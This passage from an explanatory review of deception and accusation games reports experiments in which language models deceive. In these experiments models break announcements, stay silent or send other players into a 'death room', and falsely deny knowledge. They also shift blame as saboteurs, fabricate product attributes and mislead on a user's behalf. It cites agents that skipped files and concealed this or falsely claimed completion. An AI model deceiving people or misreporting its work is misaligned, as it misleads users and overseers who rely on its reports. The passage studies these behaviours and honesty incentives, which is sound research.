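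After ten rounds, participants could choose to drop the challenge rules. Selfish players should keep the rules, because without them the seller has no reason to make an effort and the payoffs fall from 70 each to 50 and 40. Most pairs dropped them. Even with the two changes, pairs kept the rules only 35% and 36% of the time. Either player could remove the rules, so the share of individuals who wanted to keep them was probably higher.

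In the later version of this research, *Behavioral Constraints on the Design of Subgame-Perfect Implementation Mechanisms* (2021), Fehr, Powell and Wilkening included the desire for revenge in the theory and used it to design a new mechanism, which achieved high rates of truth-telling and efficiency. The failure of the original rules is therefore better evidence that mechanisms should account for anger than that challenges don't work in general.

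### Reporting without seeing the accusation coming

Chen and colleagues also tested their Simultaneous Report mechanism in the laboratory. It led people to tell the truth whether or not they knew the value for certain, and it produced more truth-telling and more efficient outcomes than various other mechanisms. When the buyer and the seller could each invest beforehand, it led them to invest efficiently. Participants were willing to use it when they had the choice, unlike those who dropped the rules with the 250-point fine.

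The simplified simultaneous game described earlier suggests one possible reason. Suppose the good is worth 70 and the buyer believes the seller makes a mistake with probability x. Under Moore and Repullo's rules, a mistake means challenging the truth or letting a lie pass. The buyer expects 35 − 60x from honesty and 20 + 40x from a lie, so honesty is better only if x is below 15%.

In the simultaneous game, a mistake means reporting 20 instead of 70. An honest buyer expects 35 − 40x and a lying one −5 + 65x, so honesty is better when x is below about 38%. Honesty therefore remains the better choice under more doubt about the other player in the simultaneous game. Such doubt undermined honesty in Aghion and colleagues' experiment. The actual mechanism has different rules, so this can only be part of the explanation.

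The seller reports without seeing the buyer's report, so the buyer also cannot believe that the seller will treat an honest report differently from a lie. Under Moore and Repullo's rules, buyers could believe that the seller would challenge honest reports and let lies stand.

### Observed accusations and equilibrium accusations

In the accusation game, accusers dispute a share G/(G + L) of favourable claims, or half when G and L are equal. In von Schenk and colleagues' experiment, unaided judges responded to only 16% of lies with an accusation. The share was 37% when every judge saw the AI's prediction.

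These rates are consistent with the theory, because the researchers set the share of lies exactly where accusing and believing pay the same. They suggest that sellers facing such accusers would profit from lying unless L were more than 5.4 times G at the 16% rate, or 1.7 times G at the 37% rate. An imperfect lie detector could therefore reduce the penalty needed to deter lies by about two-thirds, if accusers kept behaving the same way.

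Harsher penalties might not deter lying, because receivers in the punishment game punished less often when the penalty was higher. Tsebelis's theory also predicts fewer accusations as the penalty rises, but only by enough to leave a liar's expected payoff unchanged. In the punishment game, the average loss for an apparent lie rose with each increase in severity, from 4.5 points to 6.5 and then to 34. Receivers had no reward that could keep them indifferent between punishing and not punishing, so the drop in punishment did not have to offset the higher penalty. A harsher penalty could therefore deter people, but in the experiment it did so only when it was extreme and the evidence was good.

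The challenge experiments allow a more exact comparison, with Aghion and colleagues' equilibrium for noisy signals, in which buyers never lie. The rate of false challenges can vary within a range when there is a little noise, depending on how often sellers with a high signal challenge "low". Their equations give the predictions in this table:

| Signals correct | False challenges to "low", predicted | Observed |
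|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | 5% |
| 99% | 5–8% | 10% |
| 95% | 29–43% | 21% |
| 90% | 63% | 19% |

False challenges levelled off at about one in five as the signals became less reliable, instead of rising steeply as they should have. Buyers lied about half the time when the signals were 90% or 95% accurate, although they should never have lied.

In theory, a desire for revenge can explain both departures. If buyers get satisfaction from rejecting a challenge, a false challenge is less likely to succeed, so sellers make fewer of them. Sellers also become more reluctant to challenge lies, which gives buyers a reason to lie. Aghion and colleagues show that even moderate vengefulness produces an equilibrium of this kind. But sellers in the experiment still challenged at least 85% of lies, often enough to make honesty the better choice for buyers. Vengeful buyers may have made sellers cautious about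 false challenges, but much of the lying came from buyers who expected more false challenges than sellers made.

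## Experiments with language models as liars and accusers

Researchers have had language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, play games like these. A prompt gives the rules and the points at stake, and the model replies with a message or a move. In most of these experiments, the messages are about what a player has done or will do, rather than about a hidden fact such as a car's condition.

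### Lying more often when it helps

*Do Large Language Models Exhibit Spontaneous Rational Deception?* (Taylor and Bergen, 2025) tested eight models that are now old, including GPT-4 Turbo and Llama 3. The model chose option A or B and sent the other player a message in its own words before that player chose. The payoffs were those of Matching Pennies, a game of pure conflict like the coin-toss game. The prompt did not suggest lying. A message counted as deceptive if it named the option the model had not chosen.

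They ran each version of the game 144 times per model. Adding up their counts for all eight models gives these rates:

| Version | Runs with a deceptive message |
|---|---|
| Matching Pennies | 19% |
| Same, but the other player has already chosen | 4% |
| Same, with a reminder that lying is morally wrong | 9% |
| Stag Hunt, where both players do best by cooperating | 15% |
| All payoffs zero | 6% |

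Deception fell by about three-quarters when the message came too late to influence anyone, so the models responded to whether a lie could be useful. The Stag Hunt result fits this explanation less well, because lies were nearly as common there even though the players' interests largely aligned.

The models also differed greatly. In Matching Pennies, GPT-3.5 Turbo never sent a deceptive message, while Llama 3 70B did so in 71 of 144 runs, close to the equilibrium rate of one half in the coin-toss game. The moral reminder reduced GPT-4 Turbo's count from 23 to zero but Llama 3 70B's only from 71 to 58.

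Taylor and Bergen conclude that models with better reasoning tend to deceive more, but the pattern is loose. Claude Opus scored highest on their reasoning benchmark, a set of maths problems, and deceived 32 times, while Claude Sonnet scored 20 points lower and deceived 41 times.

### Promises made in the model's name

Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, tested nine newer models, including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5, in six games for three to five players:

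| Game | Choice | What makes it difficult |
|---|---|---|
| Diner's Dilemma | cheap or expensive dish | the players split the bill equally |
| El Farol Bar | go or stay at home | the bar is fun only if fewer than half go |
| Volunteer's Dilemma | volunteer or not | if nobody gives up 1 point, everyone loses 5 |
| Tragedy of the Commons | catch 0–5 fish | the lake collapses if players catch more than 3 each on average |
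| Public Goods | contribute 0–5 tokens | the pool grows by half, but everyone shares it |
| Weakest Link | effort of 0–5 | effort is costly, and the reward depends on the lowest effort |

The researchers assigned public announcements to the model and the other players, told the model what everyone had announced, and asked for its actual choice. They tested every combination of announcements. On average, the models broke their announcement in 56.6% of cases.

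The assigned announcements covered each action equally often, so a player whose announcement had no influence on its choice would contradict it half the time in the three games with two actions and five times in six in the three games with six actions. The average over all six games would be 66.7%. GPT-5-mini contradicted 66.7% of its announcements, Gemini 3 Flash 68.2%, and GPT-5 63.9%. The other six models ranged from 29% to 59%, so their announcements seem to have had some influence on their choices.

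GPT-5 largely ignored its own announcements but relied on everyone else's. In Weakest Link, the best reply to honest players is to match the lowest effort any of them has announced, and GPT-5's choices fit this rule. It broke its own announcement five times in six. Each time it did so, the switch would have raised its payoff without hurting the group, provided the others kept their word.

Shi and colleagues sorted the broken announcements by who would gain, much as Erat and Gneezy sorted lies. Models broke their announcements 73% of the time when they could gain without harming the group, and 38% of the time when their gain would have harmed it. The two kinds of opportunity mostly arose in different games, so the gap may not reflect consideration for others. Diner's Dilemma and Public Goods supplied nearly all the chances to gain by harming the group, and something else about those games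 may have made the models more likely to keep their announcements.

Some broken announcements were poor play. In the three-player El Farol Bar game, Claude Sonnet 4.5 did the opposite of what it had announced in all six possible situations. If the others had done as they announced, it would have gained in three situations and lost in the other three.

Shi and colleagues also had GPT-5.1 read the explanations that accompanied 20,428 broken announcements. For most models, the majority of these explanations showed little or no awareness of breaking a promise. The researchers conclude that the models were mainly pursuing payoffs without reflecting on honesty. But the prompt asked for only brief reasoning. The models also had not written the announcements, so they had not lied in Sobel's sense, and the experiment shows only how often a model honours a commitment that someone else made in its name.

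### Announcements the models wrote themselves

In *When Agents Lie* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), the models wrote their own announcements. Five players played ten rounds of one of the same six games. In each round, every player wrote a private plan, made a public announcement, and chose an action after reading the others' announcements. The table shows how often each model's players acted against their own announcements when all five players used that model. The figures in brackets are the share of those cases in which the private plan already differed from the announcement.

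| Game | GPT-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Llama 4 Maverick |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diner's Dilemma | 97% (100%) | 27% (98%) | 98% (100%) |
| El Farol Bar | 49% (32%) | 37% (74%) | 99% (100%) |
| Tragedy of the Commons | 74% (54%) | 54% (89%) | 10% (28%) |
| Volunteer's Dilemma | 29% (4%) | 62% (44%) | 66% (87%) |
| Public Goods | 26% (92%) | 20% (92%) | 88% (95%) |
| Weakest Link | 15% (76%) | 0% | 25% (75%) |

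No model was consistently honest or dishonest. Claude Opus 4.6 broke most of its announcements in the Volunteer's Dilemma but kept all 1,000 in Weakest Link, where players who trust each other can all choose the highest effort and do well.

The private plans help separate lies from changes of mind. When GPT-5.2 broke its announcement in the Volunteer's Dilemma, it had nearly always announced its real plan, then done something else after reading the other announcements. In the Diner's Dilemma, it nearly always planned to order the expensive dish while announcing the cheap one, which is much closer to a lie in Sobel's sense. However, the prompt for the private plan had separate questions about what the model would do and what it would say, which may have suggested that the two could differ. Shi and colleagues also warn that a written plan may not reflect the process that produces the decision.

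In the Diner's Dilemma, GPT-5.2 and Llama 4 Maverick players almost never ordered the dish they announced. GPT-5.2 players said "cheap" and ordered the expensive dish, so each earned 2 points per round. Llama players said "expensive" and ordered the cheap dish, and each earned about 3. With only two options, a lying rate of 98% is as informative as a rate of 2%, so anyone who knew the Llama players' habit could have predicted their orders almost perfectly by assuming the opposite of what they said.

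Honesty did not always lead to cooperation either. In the first round of the Diner's Dilemma, Claude players all announced "cheap" and ordered the expensive dish. In the second round, only 6% broke their announcement, but the players still ordered the expensive dish and earned 2 points. In Public Goods, GPT-5.2 and Claude players both broke nearly every announcement at first but kept more than 90% by the end. The payoffs imply that by the tenth round, Claude players contributed about two of their five tokens, while GPT-5.2 players contributed almost nothing and usually said so beforehand.

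### A trusting model among others

When Shi and colleagues had different models play the Diner's Dilemma together, the Llama player usually did worse. A single Llama player among four GPT-5.2 players earned 0.82 points per round, while the others each earned 2.37. Among four Claude players, it earned 0.02, while the others each earned 2.62.

These gaps arise because the players split the bill equally. If one player orders the cheap dish and four order the expensive one, the total is 34, and each pays 6.8. The player with the cheap dish gets 5 − 6.8 = −1.8 points and the others get 3.2. If all five order the expensive dish, everyone gets 2. Llama's average of 0.82 is what it would earn if it ordered the cheap dish in about 31% of rounds and the GPT-5.2 players never did. The same calculation gives about 52% among Claude players.

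Shi and colleagues suggest that Llama treats other players' announcements as commitments, as a credulous receiver would, whereas GPT-5.2 and Claude treat them as cheap talk. Speaking last, after hearing everyone else, didn't help Llama, which then earned only 0.23 points among GPT-5.2 players and −0.10 among Claude players. The gaps lasted all ten rounds, even though the Llama player saw each round's results and rated the others' trustworthiness.

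This explanation doesn't cover every case. When two Llama players joined three GPT-5.2 players, the Llama players earned 4.38 points each, 2.85 more than the GPT-5.2 players. The payoff gaps were also much smaller in some of the other games. A company that combines models from different developers would need to test its own combination, as Shi and colleagues recommend.

### Keeping quiet about a dangerous room

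*Four Bridges* (Casey, Simeone and colleagues, 2026) studies private knowledge about the state of the world, which makes its game more like the car sale. Four players each choose one of four rooms. Three rooms contain food and the fourth is a "death room". One player, the informed agent, receives a private message naming the death room, and the other three do not know that anyone has this information. All four can send messages before and during the vote.

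A player alone in a food room gets 2 points, and two players who share one get 1 each. Three or more in the same food room get nothing, and a player in the death room loses 1. The scoring rule implies these average payoffs for the informed agent's main options:

| Informed agent | The other three | Informed agent's score | Average score of the others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stays silent | choose rooms at random | 1.27 | 0.64 |
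| Stays silent or proposes one player per room | take the three remaining rooms | 2 | 1 |
| Discloses the death room | believe it, and chance decides who shares | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Discloses the death room and claims a food room | believe it and leave that room alone | 2 | 1.33 |

If everyone spreads out, the informed agent does well, but one uninformed player has to take the death room. The informed agent therefore gains up to half a point more by sending someone there than by making a disclosure that everyone believes. Exposure carries no penalty, so L is zero in the accusation game's terms. However, an informed agent that secures a food room for itself loses nothing by disclosing the truth.

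Casey and colleagues tested eight models from 2026 in 392 games, with each model as the informed agent in 49. They classified 73% of the games as deceptive:

| Informed model | Deceptive | Mixed | Honest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 59% | 24% | 16% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 90% | 8% | 2% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 6% | 2% | 92% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 49% | 10% | 41% |
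| Grok 4.6 | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| GLM-5.2 | 78% | 10% | 12% |

Hardly any of the 285 deceptive games involved lying in the narrow sense. In 159, the informed agent proposed that another player take the death room, often as part of a plan with one player per room. In 122, it said nothing about the danger or endorsed such a plan from someone else. Casey and colleagues classified only one game under false statements about the rooms or the agent's own knowledge, and three more under false offers to take the death room. But all 285 count as deception on Sobel's definition, because the informed agent could have sent a message that left the others better informed.

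The prompt may have encouraged some of the silence. It told the informed agent to maximise its score and marked the message about the death room as private. In one game, Claude Sonnet 5 justified its silence in its private notes by writing that a warning might be "against rules". Some models may therefore have treated the information as confidential, although the rules did not forbid sharing it.

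A stronger description of the harm made little difference for most models. In another version, the prompt told the informed agent that anyone entering the death room would be permanently eliminated. The deception rate fell from 100% to 76% for Claude Opus 5 and changed by less than ten percentage points for every other model. Gneezy's human senders, by contrast, lied about half as often when the receiver's loss rose from $1 to $10. The comparison is loose because *Four Bridges* changed only the description of the harm, not the scoring.

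### When silence becomes suspicious

Casey and colleagues also ran a version in which the uninformed players knew that one of the four had the information, but not which one. Deception fell sharply in six of the eight models, from 90% to zero for GPT-5.6 Sol and from 100% to 18% for Claude Opus 5. It stayed high for Claude Fable 5 and Grok 4.6.

Casey and colleagues suspect that the models changed because other players pressed them to say whether they had the information. The informed agent then had to either disclose it or falsely deny having it. The number of games classified under false statements rose from 1 to 42, and in 39 of those the agent denied having the information. Grok 4.6 was the informed agent in 28 of the 42. The extra scrutiny produced much more honesty but also many more lies, so a count of false statements alone would have suggested that the models had become less honest.

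### Doubting a true warning

In the original version, Casey and colleagues studied 237 uninformed agents who received an honest warning. About half expressed scepticism by challenging the warning, asking for a justification or questioning its credibility. Of these sceptics, 44% later entered the death room, compared with 21% of the others. Even when the informed agent explicitly named the death room, at least one player entered it in 81% of games.

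The payoffs make this scepticism easier to understand. Suppose a player expects to have a room to itself and then hears a warning that it is the death room. Leaving means sharing another room, which is worth at most 1 point. Staying is worth 2 if the warning is false and −1 if it is true. The player therefore gains 1 by rejecting a false warning and loses 2 by rejecting a true one. In the accusation game's terms, R = 1 and F = 2, so rejecting the warning raises the player's expected score only if more than two-thirds of such warnings are false.

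A warning from someone who is guessing is wrong three times in four. The uninformed players' prompt said that nobody could identify the death room by looking and didn't mention that anyone had been told which room it was. A player who took this to mean that nobody knew had good reason to stay. But if there is even a one-in-nine chance that the speaker knows and is telling the truth, and the speaker is otherwise guessing, leaving is as good as staying.

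The version in which everyone knew that someone had the information supports this explanation. At least one player entered the death room in only 1 of the 229 games in which the informed agent was honest, compared with 88% of honest games in the original version.

Distrust also reduced the number of points the informed agent lost by being honest. If another player ignores the warning and takes the death room, the informed agent can still have a food room to itself. It did so in 91% of the original games, and this share was about the same whether or not it had been honest. In separate games, an open model scored 1.80 on average. After changes that made it disclose the death room nearly every time, the other players mostly believed it, and it scored about 0.4 to 0.5 points less, close to the half point calculated from the scoring rule.

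### What an accusation earns in LieCraft

The game in *LieCraft* (Olson, Ratzlaff and colleagues, 2026) rewards correct accusations and penalises false ones. Players in *Four Bridges* can voice doubts, but its rules do neither. In *LieCraft*, five players go through three missions. At the start of each mission, each player secretly chooses to be a cooperator, who tries to complete the mission, or a defector, who tries to sabotage it. They play cards that help or harm the mission, see the shuffled cards and discuss who played what. At the end, the cooperators can accuse someone by majority vote. Defectors may argue, but their votes don't count.

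The researchers' example uses these points:

| Event | Points |
|---|---|
| A player chooses to be a defector | defector +2 |
| Sabotage succeeds and nobody accuses a defector | defector +5 |
| Cooperators accuse a defector | cooperators +5 |
| Cooperators accuse another cooperator | cooperators −5 |
| Cooperators accuse nobody | 0 |

If cooperators think there is a probability π that a suspect is a defector, an accusation earns them 5π − 5(1 − π) on average, which is positive only if π is above one half. The threshold in the accusation game, F/(R + F), is also one half when R and F are equal.

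Baseless accusations rarely have a positive expected payoff under these rules. If one of the four other players is a defector, a cooperator who accuses at random is right one time in four and loses 2.5 points on average. Random accusations break even with two defectors and gain points on average only with three or more.

Evidence that someone sabotaged the mission isn't necessarily enough to accuse a particular player. Olson and colleagues calculate that five cooperators playing as well as they can will still play three harmful cards about 9% of the time, because they have no better card. Suppose each of the other four players cooperates 95% of the time, and a defector always plays at least three harmful cards. The chance that there is a defector among the four is 19% before the cards appear and about 72% after three harmful cards. But without a clue to who played the cards, the probability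 for any one of the four is below 20%, too low to justify an accusation.

An exposed defector in LieCraft loses the 5-point bonus but faces no further penalty, so G = 5 and L = 0. In the accusation game, only certain exposure would deter a liar with these payoffs. LieCraft gives players another reason to cooperate, because a cooperator can earn 5 points by helping to catch someone else.

Olson and colleagues varied the points from game to game in their main experiment. Their text gives the same reward for accusing a cooperator as for accusing a defector, which contradicts their rule that correct accusations must earn more. A missing minus sign would explain this, and restoring it would match the +5 and −5 in the example and fit their calculation of balanced rewards. If the text is correct as written, the models faced no penalty for false accusations, and we can learn little from the results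 about how cautious they were.

### Better accusers and better saboteurs

Olson and colleagues ran more than 1,000 games with 12 models. Newer versions have since replaced most of these models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet chose to cooperate 95% of the time and Gemini 2.5 Flash 20%, with the other models in between. Every model sometimes chose to be a defector.

Claude rarely defected, but when it did, it was the most successful saboteur, beating the cooperators in nearly half of those games. Gemini was the best at identifying defectors, though this result is based on fewer accusations than most because Gemini was a cooperator in only a fifth of its missions. Across the 12 models, those with higher accusation scores also tended to succeed more often at sabotage. Olson and colleagues conclude that the abilities to detect and produce deception develop together. General skill at the game could also explain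 the correlation, since both tasks require a model to follow the rules and keep track of the cards.

Another problem with the accusation score is that it gives more credit for finding a defector when there are few of them. With one defector among the four other players, a correct accusation scores 4, a false one −1.25, and accusing nobody 0.5. Accusing therefore raises the expected score if the accuser is more than one-third sure, but in the example game it raises the expected payoff only if the accuser is more than half sure. On average, a cooperator who is 40% sure would gain 0.35 on the accusation score by accusing but lose 1 point in the game. The score therefore favours models that accuse too readily. It also combines false accusations and missed defectors in one number, so it can't show which models accused the largest number of honest players.

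Defectors also used accusations. Olson and colleagues had GPT-4o classify the defectors' successful deceptive statements. Blame-shifting, in which a defector under suspicion accuses someone else, accounted for half of these statements for Claude 3.7 and all of them for the two Gemma 3 models. Outright falsehoods accounted for at most 9% for any model.

These accusations benefit the defector for a different reason from those in the accusation game. If the cooperators vote to accuse one of their own, they lose 5 points, while the defector who misled them can keep the sabotage bonus. Because the penalty falls on the cooperators, raising it would not directly deter the defector, though it might make the cooperators harder to persuade.

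### Changing the rewards

In the accusation game, a larger reward for correct accusations reduces lying, while multiplying every payoff by the same number changes nothing. Olson and colleagues tested both changes on eight publicly available models. They multiplied all the rewards by ten in one version and only the reward for accusing a defector in the other, then measured how often the models defected.

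Most models responded little when all the rewards rose, as the theory predicts, but a model that ignored the numbers would have done the same. Some models did respond when only the accusation reward changed, which Olson and colleagues take as a sign that models take the payoffs into account.

In the example, multiplying the reward for a correct accusation by ten would raise it to 50 points. Cooperators would then gain on average by accusing anyone with more than a 5/55, or about 9%, chance of being guilty. Even with a single defector, accusing one of the other four players at random would earn an average of 0.25 × 50 − 0.75 × 5 = 8.75 points. The higher reward might therefore deter defectors but also make baseless accusations worthwhile. The experiment measured only how often models chose to defect, so it can't show whether cooperators accused honest players more often.

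Olson and colleagues also did not raise the penalty for false accusations on its own. If that penalty rose from 5 to 50 and the reward stayed at 5, accusers would need to be 91% sure. If they behaved as in the accusation game, they would then stop making baseless accusations, but defectors would have less to fear. Changing this penalty while recording both defections and false accusations would directly test the trade-off.

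### The effect of the story around the game

LieCraft comes with ten different stories, including a fantasy quest, an insurance company and a police force. The rules are the same in all of them, but the models' behaviour was not. These are the shares of missions in which five of the models chose to cooperate:

| Model | Fantasy | Insurance | Policing | All ten stories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 76% | 100% | 100% | 95% |
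| GPT-4o | 71% | 99% | 86% | 88% |
| Qwen2.5 | 12% | 95% | 87% | 78% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 85% | 100% | 12% | 53% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 13% | 23% | 22% | 20% |

The story affects how often models cooperate, but its effect on a particular model is hard to predict. Averaged over all 12 models, cooperation was about 60% in the fantasy story and 86% in the insurance story. Claude's results fit the explanation that models behave worse when they recognise a game and better in a realistic setting, but Gemma 3 27B cooperated far more as a fantasy adventurer than as a police officer.

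None of the experiments discussed here instructed a model to deceive. In LieCraft, the model could refuse the deceptive role, and the other games had no such role. These experiments are therefore better evidence of a model's own tendencies than games in which a prompt casts the model as a traitor. But in the announcement games and *Four Bridges*, the model was told to maximise its payoff, and the rules did not forbid misleading other players. A model may therefore treat deception as a permitted move, like bluffing in poker. People may do the same in laboratory deception games.

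### From games to deployed agents

Companies increasingly use language models as agents that carry out tasks with little supervision and may deal with other agents on a customer's behalf. The researchers who ran the two most recent kinds of experiment differ on how far their results apply to such agents. In *When Agents Lie*, Shi and colleagues warn against using the rates they measured to estimate deception in deployed systems. Casey and colleagues expect the tendencies they measured to matter in practice, because deployed agents also pursue goals and hold private information without being told to deceive.

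The Shi group's caution seems right about the numbers. Adding one sentence about who might be informed cut GPT-5.6 Sol's deception rate from 90% to zero, so neither figure would predict its behaviour under a third prompt. Most of the games also lack the penalties and lasting reputations that might restrain a deployed agent, and the deceived party is another player rather than the person who assigned the task.

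Casey and colleagues have better support for their claim that models can mislead others without being told to. They cite a more realistic experiment by Smyth and others, in which agents had to review a set of files. In most runs the agents skipped some of the files, and in most of those runs they either concealed the gap or falsely claimed to have finished. Such a report is much like the seller's claim about the car, because it concerns a fact that the agent knows and the user does not. The user can also check it by opening the files, if that is worth the time.

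## Honesty incentives proposed and tested for AI agents

The simplest way to get an honest report from an agent is to instruct it to be honest. Researchers have tested such instructions in settings where honesty would leave the agent worse off.

### Telling agents to be honest

In *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), language models acted as merchants in a simulated online market. Each model saw some of a product's true attributes and wrote a listing to attract buyers. The researchers had the full catalogue record, so they could count any added attribute it did not support as fabricated.

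The six honesty instructions tested ranged from a polite request to a checklist. When the prompt also urged the model to win sales, the models fabricated 43–93% of the attributes they added, compared with 82–99% when the prompt didn't mention honesty. A warning that fabrication would lead to complaints and a penalty worked best. It reduced the rate to 43% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 48% for GPT-4.1-mini, but Llama 3.3 70B still fabricated 72% and Gemma 3 27B 81%.

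However, these prompts contained conflicting instructions, so no model could follow the whole prompt. In the passage about sales, the model's "ONLY objective" was to beat its competitors, and an alternative version included the instruction to "Ignore generic disclaimers". The results therefore show that models often follow a competing instruction over an honesty instruction, but not that honesty instructions have no effect. All four models are also well behind current ones.

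*Trilemma* (Taraz, Kumar and Abdelnabi, 2026) creates a conflict without telling anyone to win. Employees of an imaginary company let AI agents divide up their work. Two employees, Alice and Carol, have told colleagues in confidence that they want to avoid Bob because he has harassed them, but one of the two has to work with him. Another agent keeps asking for reasons. Alice's agent can reveal the real reason, refuse to give one, accept the work with Bob or mislead the others.

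Of 140 agents running on open-weight models, which anyone can download, 135 tried to avoid Bob. Of those 135, 41 made false claims, for example that Alice was well prepared for the other task. Another 66 gave a true consideration as if it were their real reason, much like the car seller who paltered.

Taraz and colleagues then added "never lie on Alice's behalf" to a version of the prompt with strict confidentiality rules. Out of 100 agents, 30 made false claims with this instruction and 28 did without it. The number that misled others with true statements was 34 with the instruction and 38 without it. Differences this small could easily be due to chance.

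The agents did follow other instructions. Confidentiality rules cut the share of agents that revealed the wish to avoid Bob from 71% to 1%. An agent can easily check whether a message mentions Bob, but it has more room to argue about whether a message is a lie. In the version with milder rules, 20 agents noted in their reasoning that a claim was false before making it, and 18 of them then argued the doubt away. The confidentiality rules also made deception more useful by forbidding the honest explanation, and the share of agents that did not deceive fell from 38% to 21%.

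An instruction leaves the agent to judge its own honesty, and nobody pays for a lie.

### A penalty based on complaints

Yang and colleagues designed a penalty for a marketplace that cannot check whether listings are true. The platform sees only complaints, which come from some misled buyers and, by mistake, from a few satisfied ones. After each round, the platform takes four steps:

1. It works out what share of a seller's buyers complained.
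2. It ignores complaints up to a threshold of about 7.5%.
3. It multiplies any excess by a factor that rises with the seller's reputation.
4. It subtracts the result from the seller's reputation, which otherwise recovers gradually.

Buyers favour sellers with good reputations, so a penalised seller loses sales. With reputation measured from 0 to 1, the penalty for a complaint rate above the threshold is

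strength × (1 + 3.6 × reputation) × (complaint rate − 0.075)

The threshold is about one and a half times the complaint rate of honest sellers, which is 5% in the simulation. The platform can estimate that rate from the sellers with the fewest complaints, but only if enough sellers are nearly honest. This assumption is questionable because the same study found that models under competition fabricate most of what they add. Yang and colleagues suggest using a smaller group of low-complaint sellers when liars are common, but the platform would then have to know how common liars are.

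The multiplier also depends on the assumption that buyers scrutinise trusted sellers less. A value of 3.6 means that misled buyers are 4.6 times as likely to complain about a seller with no reputation as about a top-rated one. The platform cannot observe this ratio, so its designers have to guess it. In *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026), simulated customers caught 72% of a customer-service agent's lies when they began with low trust in it and 32% when they began with high trust, a ratio of only 2.25. The researchers had designed the trusting customers to check less.

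Suppose misled buyers complain 92% of the time about an unrated seller and 20% of the time about a top-rated one, and that each seller misleads 40% of buyers. Their complaint rates are then about 40% and 11%, which exceed the threshold by 32 and 3.5 percentage points. The multiplier raises the top-rated seller's penalty from about a ninth of the unrated seller's to half. The gap remains because subtracting the threshold removes a larger share of a low complaint rate. A top-rated seller could mislead one buyer in six without any penalty.

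### Honest sellers who draw complaints

False complaints keep an honest seller's reputation permanently below the maximum if the penalty has no threshold. Yang and colleagues compared their own penalty with five others. Honest sellers lost no sales under theirs and 4–11% of their sales under the others. Their welfare measure adds these lost sales to the share of misled buyers, and their penalty did best on it with all four models.

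Small sellers would probably do worse on a real platform. If each sale carries a 5% risk of a mistaken complaint, an honest seller with 1,000 sales will almost never have a complaint rate above 7.5%. An honest seller with 20 sales will exceed that rate after two complaints, and has about a 26% chance of receiving at least two. The design has no appeals or refunds, so a wrongly penalised seller can only wait for their reputation to recover.

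The buyer who complained pays nothing either, so F in the accusation game is zero. This does little harm if false complaints are honest mistakes, as they are in the model, but a rival might push an honest seller over the threshold by placing a few orders and complaining about them.

### What changed the merchants' behaviour

In these comparisons, every merchant also received a message when its reputation fell. Yang and colleagues ran a separate experiment to find out what the penalty and the message each contributed:

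| Penalty | Message | Fabrication |
|---|---|---|
| No | none | high |
| No | general advice to review its approach | about the same |
| Yes | general advice to review its approach | about the same |
| Yes | sales and reputation fell, so reverse the last change | much lower |

The penalty alone had almost no effect, although the merchants could see their ratings and sales and knew the two were connected. With the last message kept in the prompt, fabrication was 57 and 62 percentage points lower for the two models that fabricated most, and 17 and 34 points lower for the others. When the message appeared only in the round after a merchant's reputation fell, merchants started fabricating again once their reputation recovered.

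Yang and colleagues conclude that the merchants became honest out of self-interest rather than obedience. The experiment cannot establish this, because the message contains an instruction to undo the last change, and a merchant that simply obeyed would behave the same way. Sending the same message to merchants whose reputation had not fallen would separate the two explanations. The seller's own software also has to add the message, so this part of the scheme needs the cooperation of the people whose agents fabricate.

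The penalty can protect buyers even if no seller changes behavior in response, because a seller with a poor reputation reaches fewer buyers. It therefore relies less on deterrence than the fines in the accusation game do.

Knowing about the threshold did not help merchants much. Yang and colleagues told some models to stay just below it, but these models fabricated 47–77% of their additions, and their reputations collapsed. They still misled 24–35% of buyers, whereas a seller who calculated perfectly could have misled about 2% without any penalty. More capable models might come closer to that result.

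### Bonds and challenges in the Operator protocol

A marketplace penalty needs a platform that both sides accept. *Operator* (Shi and Joo, 2025) proposes a protocol that replaces the platform with bonds. An agent called the solver deposits a bond, carries out a task and publishes the result with supporting evidence. If nobody challenges the result within a set period, it stands and the solver gets the bond back. If someone challenges it, the network selects one or more verifiers to decide who is right, and a successful challenger wins the solver's bond. Anyone can then challenge the verifiers' ruling in the same way, which puts the verifiers' bonds at risk. The process ends when a ruling goes unchallenged.

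The solver is the sender here, and the challenger is the accuser. The solver's bond serves as both L and R, as in the car sale when the arbitrator gives the liar's penalty to the accuser. The protocol can also require a bond from the challenger, which serves as F. Unlike Moore and Repullo's rules, the protocol relies on outsiders to settle the dispute.

Shi and Joo's central condition is

solver's bond > cost of a challenge ÷ probability of an error

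If a challenge costs 1 and 2% of results are wrong, the bond must be more than 50. The paper claims that honesty is then "strictly dominant", meaning it pays better than cheating whatever anyone else does.

That claim is false. If nobody challenges results, a solver who fakes the work keeps the payment and saves the effort. Universal honesty is not even an equilibrium, for the same reason as in the accusation game. If every result were correct, no bond would be large enough to satisfy the condition, and nobody would pay to challenge. Shi and Joo miss this partly because they use the same symbol for the probability that a result is wrong and the probability that someone challenges a wrong result.

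Some errors therefore have to persist. If challengers cannot check a result first, they break even when

error rate = (cost + challenger's bond) ÷ (solver's bond + challenger's bond)

With a cost of 1, a solver's bond of 100 and no challenger's bond, the error rate is 1%. Adding a challenger's bond of 10 raises it to 11/110, or 10%. If challengers can instead pay 1 for a decisive check and challenge only wrong results, they never forfeit their bond, and the error rate stays at 1%.

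Suppose a solver gains 20 by faking the work. Challengers then have to examine or dispute one result in six to make cheating unattractive, since 20/(20 + 100) = 1/6. For 10,000 results, the averages are:

| | False results | Exposed | Honest results challenged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blind challenges, no challenger's bond | 100 | 17 | 1,650 |
| Blind challenges, challenger's bond of 10 | 1,000 | 167 | 1,500 |
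| Decisive check before any challenge | 100 | 17 | 0 |

Without a way to check, the challenger's bond produces ten times as many false results and spares only 150 honest solvers a challenge. Shi and Joo note that a challenger's bond requires a larger solver's bond. In this example the increase is large, since keeping errors at 1% would take a solver's bond of 1,090.

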